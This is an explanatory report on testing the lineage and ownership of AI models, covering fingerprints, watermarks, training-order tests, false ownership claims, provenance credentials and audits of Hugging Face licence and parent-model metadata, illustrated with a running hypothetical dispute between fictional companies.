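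Across two benchmarks that together covered more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of real links with 3,000 prompts, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were correct. But with only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of reported links were correct. If the bank tested an insurance model against general-purpose controls, it might mistake ordinary insurance vocabulary for evidence of inheritance.

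### Shared mistakes

*Stemma* is named after a method scholars use to trace manuscripts. If two copies of a text contain the same odd mistake, one scribe probably copied from the other or both used the same source. The equivalent here is an unusual wrong answer that the original model gives to a multiple-choice question.

To fingerprint Basalt's model, an examiner would ask it 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. The examiner would then drop any question if the model's answer changes when the options are reordered, if the model only narrowly prefers its answer, or if an unrelated model makes the same mistake. The best 40 questions would form the fingerprint. The examiner would ask Wren each one with the options in four different orders and count how many of the 160 replies repeat the original mistake.

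In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched that parent on 10. The gap was much smaller with randomly chosen questions, where the fine-tuned version matched the parent on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

In its main test, *Stemma* compared 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. At a threshold that wrongly classed 1% of the unrelated pairs as related, it recognised 87.8% of the related ones, while the method from Nikolić and colleagues recognised 19.4%. Much of the difference came from prompt format, since the examiners had often built a fingerprint with plain text and then queried the suspect model through a chat template. When every model received plain text, the older method was slightly better overall at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, but *Stemma* still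 recognised more related pairs at the 1% threshold. A customer of Harbour usually cannot choose the format, so the mixed-format result is more relevant to the bank.

A match in this benchmark means only that two models belong to the same family, so two fine-tunes of one base count as related even though neither is the other's parent.

### Watermarks, trigger sets and self-description

Basalt can make recognition easier by planting the evidence itself. To create a model watermark, it might train its model to give particular replies to a secret trigger set of nonsense questions. Suppose it writes 20 triggers and picks each reply at random from 1,000 words. An unrelated model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each reply, so the chance of three or more matches is roughly

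(20 × 19 × 18)/(3 × 2 × 1) × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 1 in 900,000

The watermark would therefore still be strong evidence even if Finch's fine-tuning erased 17 of the 20 replies. The calculation assumes that Basalt chose the replies before it saw Wren.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* that the extra training needed to plant a watermark can be expensive and can make the model worse. A trigger set works best while it is secret. If Basalt shows the questions to a court or an auditor, a publisher who learns of them can block them or retrain the model to answer them differently.

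Some watermarks are instead patterns that the company running a model adds to the text as the model generates each word. These don't help Basalt, because Finch has the weights and can run the model without adding the pattern, as Kuditipudi and colleagues point out.

Asking Wren who made it is a much easier test, but the reply is weak evidence because a model learns to name its maker from text. If some of Lectern's 200,000 answers contained the words "I am a model made by Lectern", Wren might repeat them, even though it contains none of Lectern's weights. Finch could also train Wren to name Finch, and Harbour could add a hidden instruction that makes it name Harbour. An unexpected name is a good reason to ask Finch about its training data, but it doesn't establish whose weights Finch used.

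### The order of the training data

Developers normally shuffle their training data, and the random order also leaves traces in an ordinary model. The model predicts text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this effect to test for descent and call it *palimpsestic*, after parchments on which older writing shows faintly beneath newer writing.

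Basalt would start with its record of the order in which the training documents were fed to its model. It would measure the probability Wren assigns to each document, then check whether later documents tend to score higher. The null hypothesis is that Wren is independent of Basalt's training run. If so, Wren's scores could follow Basalt's shuffled order only by chance, even if Finch trained on exactly the same documents.

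With five documents there are 120 equally likely orders, so an unrelated model would rank them in exactly Basalt's order once in 120 tries. A real test uses far more documents, because the effect is tiny. The correlation between probability and position is typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For small correlations, the strength of the evidence is roughly

*t* ≈ *ρ*√*n*

where *ρ* is the correlation and *n* is the number of text samples. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 samples give *t* = 1, which could easily be chance. A million samples give *t* = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Examiners can reduce the number they need by subtracting the scores of an unrelated model, which removes the effect of some texts being easier to predict than others.

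Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public fine-tunes of the Pythia and OLMo models, whose training data order is public. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the clearest failures were small models that had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text.

The test also exposed an apparent error in a public record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of its dataset with duplicates removed. The test found no trace of that version's order in the model (p = 0.91), but found strong evidence of the order of the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers often use this model to study training, so the mistake could have affected their results.

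For most commercial models, only the developer can run the test, because nobody else knows the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer reveal the order of only some of its documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result. The owner of the suspect model only has to let the examiner query it. The test works even if the model is available only through a service that returns text, since the examiner can estimate the probabilities from the replies.

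A version that uses only text the suspect has already produced can work with a few hundred tokens, but it requires retraining the last part of Basalt's model several times on reshuffled data. In experiments with very small models, it stopped working once the suspect had been trained further on about 1% as many documents as the original run used.

Rejecting the null hypothesis does not quite prove that Wren contains Basalt's weights, because generated text can also carry the trace. A model that learned from enough of Basalt's answers would also depend on Basalt's training run. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper with three of the same authors, tests for independence using the weights, a more direct approach when the weights are public.

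### Several possible parents

The bank may not know whom to suspect. If it ran a test with a 1% false positive rate on each of 50 unrelated candidates, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors were independent. Qiu and colleagues found that several existing methods made more false matches when given longer lists of candidates that did not include a parent.

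Their alternative, the Model Provenance Set, tests all the candidates together. Its null hypothesis is that every candidate is equally far from the suspect. If one is significantly closer than the average, the method moves it to a list of likely ancestors and tests the rest again, stopping when no remaining candidate is significantly closer. For Wren, it might list only Basalt's model. In trials with two real ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96% of the time and listed an average of 2.1 models.

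The method is mathematically guaranteed, at the usual setting, to list every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95% of the time as the number of prompts grows without limit. This limits the risk of missing an ancestor, but not the risk of listing a model that isn't one. The guarantee also depends on true ancestors being measurably closer to the suspect than the other candidates are, so adding prompts won't help if heavy fine-tuning has removed the resemblance.

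Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value as a "non-infringement score", where a high value counts in the suspect's favour. That goes too far, because a high p-value means the test found no candidate that stood out. This could also happen if Finch had disguised Wren or if Basalt's model was missing from the list.

### Searching two million models

Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, according to Cisco. If Basalt searched all of them for descendants with a test that had a 1% false positive rate, it would get about 20,000 false matches. If 500 of the models really descended from Basalt's, and the test found 87.8% of them, as *Stemma* did in its benchmark, Basalt would also get 439 real matches. About 98% of all the matches would be false.

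The general formula for the share of matches that are correct is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of tested models that are real descendants, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. In the search above, *π* is 0.00025. If Basalt instead tested a single model after a former Finch employee had reported copying, *π* might be 0.5, and a match would be correct about 99% of the time. The same result from the same test can therefore be almost worthless or very strong, depending on why Basalt ran it.

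Small benchmarks cannot show that a test's false positive rate is low enough for a search of this size. If modelDNA wrongly matched 2.7% of unrelated pairs, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 107 such pairs. At that rate, a search of 2 million models would produce 54,000 false matches. For Cisco's 56 unrelated pairs, the equivalent rate is about 5%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need to test about 3 million independent unrelated pairs without a false match.

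The training-order test has a major advantage here, because its false positive rate can be calculated from the random shuffle of the training data instead of estimated on a benchmark. If Basalt accepted only p-values below 10⁻⁸, it would expect 0.02 false matches among 2 million unrelated models. But the test takes many queries per model, so Basalt would do better to start with a test that needs fewer queries and run this one only on the matches.

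### Changes that hide a parent

None of these tests works after every kind of change. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberate attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. The main weaknesses are:

| Test | What can defeat it |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | Rearranging or rotating the weights so that the answers stay the same; changing the number of layers |
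| Singular values | Retraining on a very large scale; they survive rearrangement and rotation |
| Agreement on the next token | Heavy fine-tuning, a different prompt format, or deliberate noise in the answers |
| Shared mistakes | Training on the question set from which the examiner draws |
| Trigger set | Fine-tuning that erases the replies, or a filter that blocks the questions |
| Training order | Further training that badly damages the model; a missing record of the order |

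Some of these changes leave traces of their own. If two models have very similar singular values but their weights don't match position by position, somebody may have rearranged the weights to hide a copy. modelDNA reports this pattern as an anomaly.

Tests on image generators have similar limits. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents LineagePrint, which traces a generator to its base model from a small set of its images. It identified the right base for 551 of 576 image sets from lightly fine-tuned or merged models, but for only 1 of 360 sets from heavily restyled ones. Swapping only the decoder, which turns a model's internal result into a picture, made images from one version of Stable Diffusion look like another's.

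### Which model came first

A similarity score such as the cosine is the same in both directions, so a score of 0.999 between Wren and Basalt's model would fit Finch copying Basalt, Basalt copying Finch, or both starting from a third company's weights. A weight test alone therefore cannot expose Corvid's trick of passing off e95a, a further-trained Wren, as Wren's parent.

Some methods try to infer the direction of descent by comparing many models. Bin Adil and Aamir cite two that build family trees from the distances between models' weights and assumptions about how such trees usually look. These methods could be useful for mapping a repository, but a company accused of copying could reasonably object to being judged by assumptions about what is typical.

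The training-order test gives better evidence of which model came from which. If Wren's memorisation of documents follows the random order of Basalt's training data, information must have passed from Basalt's run to Wren. Corvid would need to show the same for e95a, using the data order from the run that supposedly created it. The order must come from a record that the claimant fixed before seeing the suspect model, because anyone can sort documents by how well Wren has memorised them and present the result as a training log.

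## False ownership claims and valid records that contradict each other

Anyone can invent a watermark for a finished model, just as anyone can invent a training order to fit one. Suppose Basalt plants a secret trigger set in its model and publishes the weights. Corvid downloads them, invents its own trigger set and says that Basalt copied the model from Corvid. A judge tries both trigger sets, and the model gives the expected replies to both.

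### Two marks in one model

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, call this an *ambiguity attack*. Corvid could add a mark by training the downloaded model a little further on triggers of its own, which changes the weights. It could also leave the weights alone, search for inputs that already produce the replies it wants, and use those as its mark. Fan and colleagues argue that this search can always succeed if the model's ordinary performance doesn't depend on the mark.

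They forged marks in this second way for image classifiers with two older kinds of watermark. One hides a 256-bit string in the weights, and the other uses a trigger set. The table gives the share of each mark that the verification test detected, before and after fine-tuning on two other image collections.

| Watermark | State of the model | Genuine mark | Forged mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits hidden in the weights | Original | 100% | 100% |
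| Bits hidden in the weights | Fine-tuned on either collection | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger set | Original | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger set | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Trigger set | Fine-tuned on Caltech-101 | 43.6% | 46.8% |

Forging a mark took 50 to 100 seconds, at most 5% of the time needed to train the model. The forged trigger sets survived fine-tuning slightly better than the genuine ones, so a judge can't identify the genuine mark by how well it survives.

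Fan and colleagues proposed tying the mark to performance by training models that work well only with the right secret input, called a passport. A forged passport should then give poor results, but other researchers later found substitutes that keep accuracy high, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues recount in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023).

A *timestamped commitment* is a simpler remedy. Before releasing the model, Basalt hashes its name, weights and trigger set together and publishes the hash somewhere that records the date reliably, such as Sigstore's public log. The triggers stay secret until Basalt discloses them, and anyone can then recompute the hash. Corvid needed Basalt's weights to make its mark, so its commitment must be later than Basalt's. The hash has to cover the trigger set as well as the weights. Otherwise Basalt could prove that it had the weights by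 that date, but not that it hadn't invented the mark later.

If Corvid added its mark by training the download further, Basalt can also produce a copy of the model that carries only Basalt's mark. Every copy that Corvid can produce has both marks, unless Corvid has removed Basalt's. This comparison favours Basalt, but it doesn't help if Corvid found its mark without changing the weights, because Basalt's original would respond to Corvid's triggers in the same way. The judge would then have to rely on the dates.

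Comparing copies works only if marks rarely show up by accident. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark for image classifiers and tests it on three image collections. Marked models gave the expected answer to 100% of the triggers, and unmarked models to none. The test reports a match when a model gives the expected answer to more than 20% of the triggers, and an older watermark came close to that threshold, at 18.6%, on an unmarked model. DeepTracer's 0% is partly by design, because the method discards any trigger to which an unmarked model gives the expected answer. The figures also come from models with one mark or none, so they don't show how well a judge could decide between two competing marks.

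Yang and colleagues designed their mark to survive when someone trains a new model on the marked model's answers. In tests of three such training methods, the new models matched on 31.5% to 100% of the triggers. If Lectern had put a similar mark in its model, Wren might carry it too, so a match would be evidence of Lectern's influence but not of weight lineage.

### A claim prepared in advance

A commitment does not protect Basalt if Corvid prepares its claim before Basalt's model exists. Liu and colleagues studied this harder case. A *claimant* says that somebody else's model derives from its own *source model*. The *suspect* is the company that released the disputed model, and a *judge* decides between them. The claimant submits a trigger set and the commitment it published earlier, and the judge works out an accuracy score for each model:

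*score* = (triggers that get the expected unusual answer) / (all triggers)

The claimant wins if all of the following are true:

- The source model scores above a threshold, *T*.
- The suspect's model also scores above *T*.
- The source model and trigger set match the commitment.
- The commitment is older than any that the suspect made for its own model.

Suppose that in January Corvid publishes a commitment to one of its models and 100 triggers. Basalt starts training in March, without using anything of Corvid's, and releases its model in June. Corvid then discloses the triggers, and Basalt's model gives the expected answer to 68 of them. If *T* is 50%, Corvid's ownership claim succeeds. Its timestamp is genuine, but it proves only that the trigger set is older than Basalt's model, not that an independent model would have answered differently.

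Models trained separately for the same task share some mistakes because they learn similar patterns from similar data. A trigger set is good evidence only if it avoids those mistakes, but the claimant chooses the triggers and the judge looks only at the scores. In the earlier watermark example, a few matches were strong evidence only because Basalt had picked the replies at random. If it had picked replies that most models give anyway, even 20 matches would not have been evidence.

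Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership tests, 11 based on watermarks and 5 on fingerprints. All rely on a trigger set, or something equivalent, that the claimant can manipulate. The survey left out watermarks stored directly in the weights, which are easy to remove.

### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold makes false claims harder to win but lets more thieves escape. Suppose the judge wants to choose a threshold before hearing any cases. It trains its own source model with an honest set of 100 triggers, then tests five independent models and five altered copies. The independent models score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12. The copies score 48, 61, 75, 83 and 96. Corvid's false claim, as before, scores 68.

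| Threshold | Copies caught | Corvid's false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 of 5 | Succeeds |
| 30 | 5 of 5 | Succeeds |
| 45 | 5 of 5 | Succeeds |
| 70 | 3 of 5 | Fails |
| 90 | 1 of 5 | Fails |

With honest triggers, any threshold from 15 to 45 would separate the copies from the independent models perfectly. To reject Corvid's claim, the judge has to set the threshold above 68, and would then miss the copies that scored 48 and 61. A thief who knows the threshold can also keep altering a stolen model until its score falls below it.

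Liu and colleagues considered three ways to set the threshold. A lenient judge could use the highest score of any independent model (12 in this example), and a strict judge could use the lowest score of any copy (48). They thought the halfway point (30) was the most sensible choice in practice.

Researchers tried false claims against six of the 16 tests, using 100 triggers each time. The claims beat the halfway threshold in every trial. The strict threshold stopped them for the watermark Li (b) on two standard image collections. It also stopped them for the watermark DAWN in one of three trials on CIFAR-10, where the false claim scored 69.3% against a threshold of 76%. But Li (b)'s strict threshold on those two collections was 100%, so a thief could escape by changing the model's answer to a single trigger.

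One target was Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service from Amazon. The researchers trained their own source model on a public collection of faces. They had no information about Amazon's training data or the design of its model. These were the results, in percent:

| Ownership test | Halfway threshold | Strict threshold | Score of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (watermark using unrelated images) | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |
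| EWE (watermark entangled with ordinary data) | 2.9 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Li (b) (watermark in ordinary-looking images) | 55.5 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| DAWN (watermark in some of the answers sent to customers) | 26.0 | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Lukas (fingerprint) | 28.5 | 36.0 | 68.4 |
| DI (fingerprint based on training data) | 14.1 | 8.2 | 99.9 |

The task had only two possible answers, so a score of 68% is less striking than it would be with ten, but it was still enough to win under every test. For EWE and DI, some real copies scored below some independent models. This is why the strict threshold is the lower of the two thresholds for those tests, and it would have made them unreliable here even with an honest claimant. DI measures how differently the suspect's model responds to the claimant's training data and to other data. When run honestly on Rekognition, it gave 0%, suggesting that Amazon had probably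 not used the researchers' face collection, while the false claim scored 99.9%.

All these trials involved image classifiers, and the claimant needed data similar to the suspect's. A model trained on rare or private data may be safer from false claims. Language models also share mistakes, and *Stemma* screens its questions for these, but that safeguard depends on an honest examiner. The image trials don't show how often a false claim against a language model would succeed.

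### Limiting the claimant's choices

The judge can run the claimant's triggers on independent models of its own, much as the next-token test uses control models. If those models also look stolen, the judge should reject the claim. Liu and colleagues warn that a claimant could learn about the judge's models by bringing many claims, so the judge should limit the number of claims or make them costly. The judge can afford to train its own models if they are small image classifiers. For a model the size of Basalt's, the judge would probably have to use public models and make sure that none descends from the claimant's model or the suspect's.

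Alternatively, the judge could generate the triggers. For a fingerprint, the judge can do this after a dispute arises. A watermark needs its triggers before the owner finishes training, so the judge would have to generate them for every watermarked model, although few would ever be disputed.

Suspects can also protect themselves in advance by training their models to resist misleading inputs. On CIFAR-10, this cut the score of a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as normal training. The reduced score would still exceed the 29% halfway threshold for the Adi watermark.

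*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) restricts what counts as a fingerprint. Most fingerprints compare the suspect model's answers with whatever answers the source model gives, so a claimant can benefit from inputs that every competent model answers alike. With FIT-Print, the owner chooses a target, such as a logo of 16 × 16 black and white squares, then adjusts a set of test images until the source model's responses encode the logo's 256 bits. The owner registers the model, images and logo with a trusted third party, which records the date. In a dispute, the judge runs the images through the suspect model and counts the bits that differ from the logo's.

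A model that responded at random would get about 128 of the 256 bits wrong. The probability of *m* or fewer errors in *k* random bits is

*P* = Σ C(*k*, *d*) / 2ᵏ, summed from *d* = 0 to *m*

where C(*k*, *d*) is the number of ways to choose which *d* bits are wrong. For 256 bits and at most 80 errors, this is just under one in a billion, so the judge treats 80 errors or fewer as a match.

In tests on small image classifiers, FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies, most of which the researchers had altered, and made no false match in 144 comparisons with independent models. One older fingerprint wrongly matched 31% of the independent models, and another matched 40%. Shao and colleagues also tried to get false claims past their own method, but every independent model still had too many errors to match.

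But the one-in-a-billion figure assumes that the test images are random, and a cheat would choose them carefully. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the method resists false claims, and that the registry it relies on does not yet exist. They also applied the method to two language models, GPT-2 and BERT. Both produced the target pattern with few enough errors, but this doesn't show that the method would resist false claims about language models.

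The training-order test needs a similar safeguard, because an early timestamp doesn't prove that the claimant's order was random. Deriving the shuffling seed from the data, as Choi and colleagues proposed for training logs, would leave the claimant little control over the order.

### Rejecting a false parent

A false claim can also involve a genuine relative. Suppose a company has a copy of Wren's grandparent and presents it as the parent to gain credit for Finch's starting point. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, describe a test meant to reject such claims. It rests on the idea that the parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed. To represent the change, the examiner builds an artificial model with the weights

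*W*(change) = *W*(start) + *W*(parent) − *W*(child)

where *W*(start) stands for the weights from which the parent's own training began. The examiner gives the same inputs to the parent, the child and the artificial model, and condenses each one's responses into a list of numbers. A small trained network combines the lists for the child and the artificial model. The final score is the cosine similarity between the combined list and the parent's.

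For one family of image classifiers, the scores fell steadily with each generation:

| Relationship to the child | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 to 0.20 |

Shang and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the test rejects false parents. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It ranged from 0.952 to 0.999 across four model families. For Llama 3 it was 0.977, but that family had only 27 models, so the result is less certain than three decimal places suggest.

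The test assumes that a trusted authority has both models' weights and knows how the child was trained. It also assumes that model-hosting platforms keep the parent's starting weights where the claimant cannot alter them. The bank has no such record for Corvid's e95a. Corvid's claim also differs from the false claims that Shang and colleagues describe. Those involve relatives such as a grandparent, whereas e95a may be Wren's child.

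### Signatures in a model's probabilities

Some disputes are about which model produced an answer. A provider can make a cheaper model pass some of the identity checks that customers run on paid services. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a check that is much harder to fake.

Near the end of its calculation, a typical language model rescales a list of *d* numbers to a fixed length, so every possible list lies on the same sphere. The model then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. This multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions. Each model has its own matrix and therefore its own ellipse.

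A case with two dimensions shows how the check works. Suppose the rescaled list is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Lectern's model multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 3, giving (1.2, 2.4). To test this output, an examiner reverses the multiplication and checks the length:

(1.2/2)² + (2.4/3)² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1

If the examiner instead tests it against a model that multiplies by 1 and 4, the result is 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8. The output is not on that model's ellipse, so that model didn't produce it.

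Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four public models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. Each output was closer to the model that produced it than to any other, by several orders of magnitude. The check could also distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

To forge an output by any known method, an outsider has to work out the ellipse from the model's past outputs. This takes about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 of them, which is five in two dimensions but 8.4 million for Llama 3 8B, where *d* is 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting enough outputs at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

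| Target | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, at its estimated maximum size | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger then has to fit an ellipse to the outputs. The time this takes grows with *d*⁶, so doubling *d* makes it 64 times as long. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipse of a 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years. This protection is still less secure than a cryptographic signature, and Finlayson and colleagues cannot rule out that somebody will find a faster method.

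The protection applies only while the model's weights are secret. Anyone can calculate the ellipse of a model with public weights, such as Basalt's or Wren. Lectern could give its ellipse to a third party, which could then check disputed outputs without seeing the rest of the model. The third party would have to be trustworthy, because anyone who has the ellipse can also produce outputs that fit it. It would also need to check that the outputs came from the same conversation, because a forger might splice together genuine outputs from different ones.

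The check also needs the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to these probabilities, and only for a few models. Finch saved only the text of Lectern's 200,000 answers, so the check could not show where they came from. The check could not trace a model's descendants either, because changing the weights can change the ellipse.

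### A valid credential and a contradictory watermark

Two valid pieces of evidence can conflict even without a rival claimant. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced AI-generated images with a valid credential that mentions only human editing and a watermark that reveals their AI origin. They call this an *Integrity Clash*. The credentials follow C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of an image's history. C2PA software checks the signature on the record, while a watermark detector examines the pixels. Neither uses the other's result. An image can be in any of four states:

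| | No AI watermark detected | AI watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid credential** | No evidence of origin | Evidence from the watermark alone |
| **Valid credential** | Evidence from the credential alone | Two pieces of evidence, which may agree or conflict |

When both are present, they conflict unless the credential discloses the AI origin. In the experiment, the accurate credential listed the image generator Stable Diffusion XL as the creator and gave the source type as AI. The misleading one recorded an edit in a photo editor and omitted the source type. Both credentials passed the signature check because C2PA does not require signers to declare an AI origin.

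Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images and put each through four combinations of watermarking and signing, for 2,000 test cases. They made 1,500 more by compressing, cropping or simulating a screenshot of each watermarked image before attaching a misleading credential. A check that compares the credential's contents with the watermark detector's result classified all 3,500 cases correctly.

The perfect score mostly shows that the watermark survived mild editing. The researchers had added it themselves and knew which 256 bits to look for. Once the detector finds the watermark, spotting the missing disclosure is easy. Someone determined to hide an image's origin could try to remove the watermark, and researchers have shown that many image watermarks can be removed.

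A joint check would be useful for models too. If Finch signed a model card that named no parent, the bank would notice the omission only by comparing the card with the result of a weight test, so it should check every signed list of parents against the weights where it can.

Conflicts between records of a model, however, are harder to interpret. In the image experiment, the researchers knew the watermark was genuine. A mark in a model often comes from a company that stands to gain from a match, and the company's claim may be false. C2PA also has a standard field for AI origin, but publishers disagree about what counts as a model's parent. Suppose Finch signs a statement that Wren's only ancestor under Cisco's five conditions is Basalt's model, and a trigger set then reveals Lectern's watermark in Wren. A joint check would report a contradiction, but the statement and the watermark result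 could both be correct, because the watermark could have reached Wren through Lectern's answers, which don't count as descent under those conditions.

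## Audits of the records kept on public models

A joint check compares a written claim with a measurement, but most models on Hugging Face have no machine-readable record of their parent models. Several research teams have counted how often publishers fill in these records, and Cisco and VAIL have compared one company's records with fingerprints.

### The lineage fields on Hugging Face

A model card on Hugging Face is a text file with a block of machine-readable fields at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes three fields that record lineage. `base_model` holds the parent's identifier, or a list of parents if the model is a merge, and `datasets` lists the training datasets. The site displays both on the model's page, and users can search for every model with a given parent listed. The third field, `base_model_relation`, records whether the link is a "finetune", "adapter", "quantized"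 or "merge". If the publisher leaves it blank, the site infers the type.

These fields suit simple cases better than Wren. Finch can name Basalt's model as the base, but it has no identifiers to enter for the two copies it merged, because it never released them. There is no relation type for a teacher, and if Finch listed Lectern's model as a base model, the site might wrongly present Wren as a merge of Basalt's and Lectern's weights. The `datasets` field takes the identifiers of datasets on Hugging Face, but Finch's file of answers is private. Finch can explain all this in the text of the card, but software that reads only the fields will miss it.

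The person who fills in a field may not have trained the model. According to Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*, anyone with the "write" or "admin" role can edit files in all of an organisation's repositories, while a "contributor" can edit only those they created. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that outsiders can propose changes unless the owner has turned this feature off. For example, nielsr, who works for Hugging Face, proposed adding a licence and a base model to another publisher's card in *Add metadata and improve model card*. Many software libraries also fill in fields automatically when someone uploads a model.

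Publishers can also skip the card altogether. Hugging Face tells newcomers in its course that a card is not a requirement.

### How many models name a parent

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the fields of all 1,922,385 models that Hugging Face listed on 8 August 2025. They found a base model recorded for 568,496 of them (29.6%) and a training dataset for 136,890 (7.1%).

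The total behind the 29.6% includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name. Nobody knows how many such models there are, so the figure does not show what share of derived models disclose a parent. A blank field may also mean that the publisher forgot, that the parent is private, that the upload was a quick experiment (only 7.7% of the models had received at least one "like"), or that somebody wanted to hide the parent. The count does not distinguish these cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how many publishers are concealing a parent.

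Training data is different, because every trained model has some. Someone who only quantises or merges existing models may reasonably leave the datasets to the parents' cards, but this can hardly explain all of the 93% that name no dataset. The researchers found 12,514 different dataset names on the cards they followed, but could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site.

### Missing licences and lost notices

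Licences can also record a model's lineage. MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause are *permissive* licences, which let people reuse a work freely if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The notice names the rights holder, so if Wren's files still contained Basalt's notice, the bank would have a clue to Wren's parent even if the `base_model` field were blank.

Jewitt and colleagues linked datasets to the models that named them, and those models to the GitHub applications whose code loaded them. This gave 124,278 chains. They then took the chains in which all three items had a permissive label, and looked for the documents that the label implies:

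| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The same pattern appears in the full set of chains, whatever the label: 96.5% of datasets and 93.4% of models had no separate licence file, compared with 39.8% of applications. This is probably because GitHub users conventionally put a licence file in the main folder, while Hugging Face asks for the licence as a field on the card. Large organisations do no better. Only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations had both documents.

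Notices also disappear when someone reuses a work that had the right documents. Only 16 of 58 models (27.59%) kept the notice of a properly documented dataset, and only 121 of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application (5.75%) kept the model's notice. Of the 2,227 applications that used at least one such dataset or model, 142 (6.38%) kept any of the notices. The first figure is imprecise because it rests on 58 links, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 40% if the links were independent. The search required the exact wording apart from punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed rephrased notices.

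The law is unsettled on whether a model must carry the notice of a dataset it was trained on, and the researchers do not try to answer that question. A missing notice matters to the bank either way, because it leaves one less clue to where the model came from.

These chains all depend on what publishers declare, so the audit cannot include a model whose record lists neither a dataset nor an ancestor with one. Publishers who fill in these fields may or may not be more careful than others, so the results could err in either direction if applied to the rest of the site.

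### Which licence duties survive

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second audit by the same group, tracks what happens to licence labels along 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. It sorts licences by the duties they impose. Copyleft and sharealike licences require derived works to keep the same or compatible terms. Machine-learning licences forbid certain uses, such as surveillance, and restrictive Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or modification.

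Among chains where the dataset, model and application all had a recognised licence, the permissive label survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Every category with heavier duties survived less than 7% of the time. Sharealike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 cases. The duties disappeared at different steps. Machine-learning licences passed from dataset to model 55.8% of the time, but from model to application only 4.2%. Copyleft licences passed from dataset to model only 0.9% of the time. Their rate from model to application was 39.0%, perhaps because software developers have used copyleft for decades and have tools that check for it.

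The 95.1% does not show that developers carefully pass on permissive terms, because a developer who put Apache 2.0 on everything without looking upstream would score 100% for permissive licences and zero for the rest. Real developers seem to behave somewhat like this, since when a copyleft dataset went into a model, the model was labelled permissive 93.1% of the time.

Jewitt and colleagues also found that 62.3% of the chains pass through at least one item with no declared licence. A popular dataset appears in thousands of chains, so a few datasets have a large effect on this figure. For example, 243 models use ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled pictures with no declared licence, and 1,709 applications use those models. The count also includes items whose licence field contains "other", which Hugging Face tells publishers to enter for a custom licence. Some of these items may therefore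 link to clear terms. The researchers acknowledge that the figure may be too high for reasons like this.

A changed licence label is a poor guide to a model's ancestry, though the change does not prove a breach. The popular text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label, but of the 21 training datasets listed on its card, nine have no declared licence and three have sharealike terms. That card does list the datasets. If Wren's card said only "Apache 2.0", the bank could not tell whether Basalt had released its model on the same terms.

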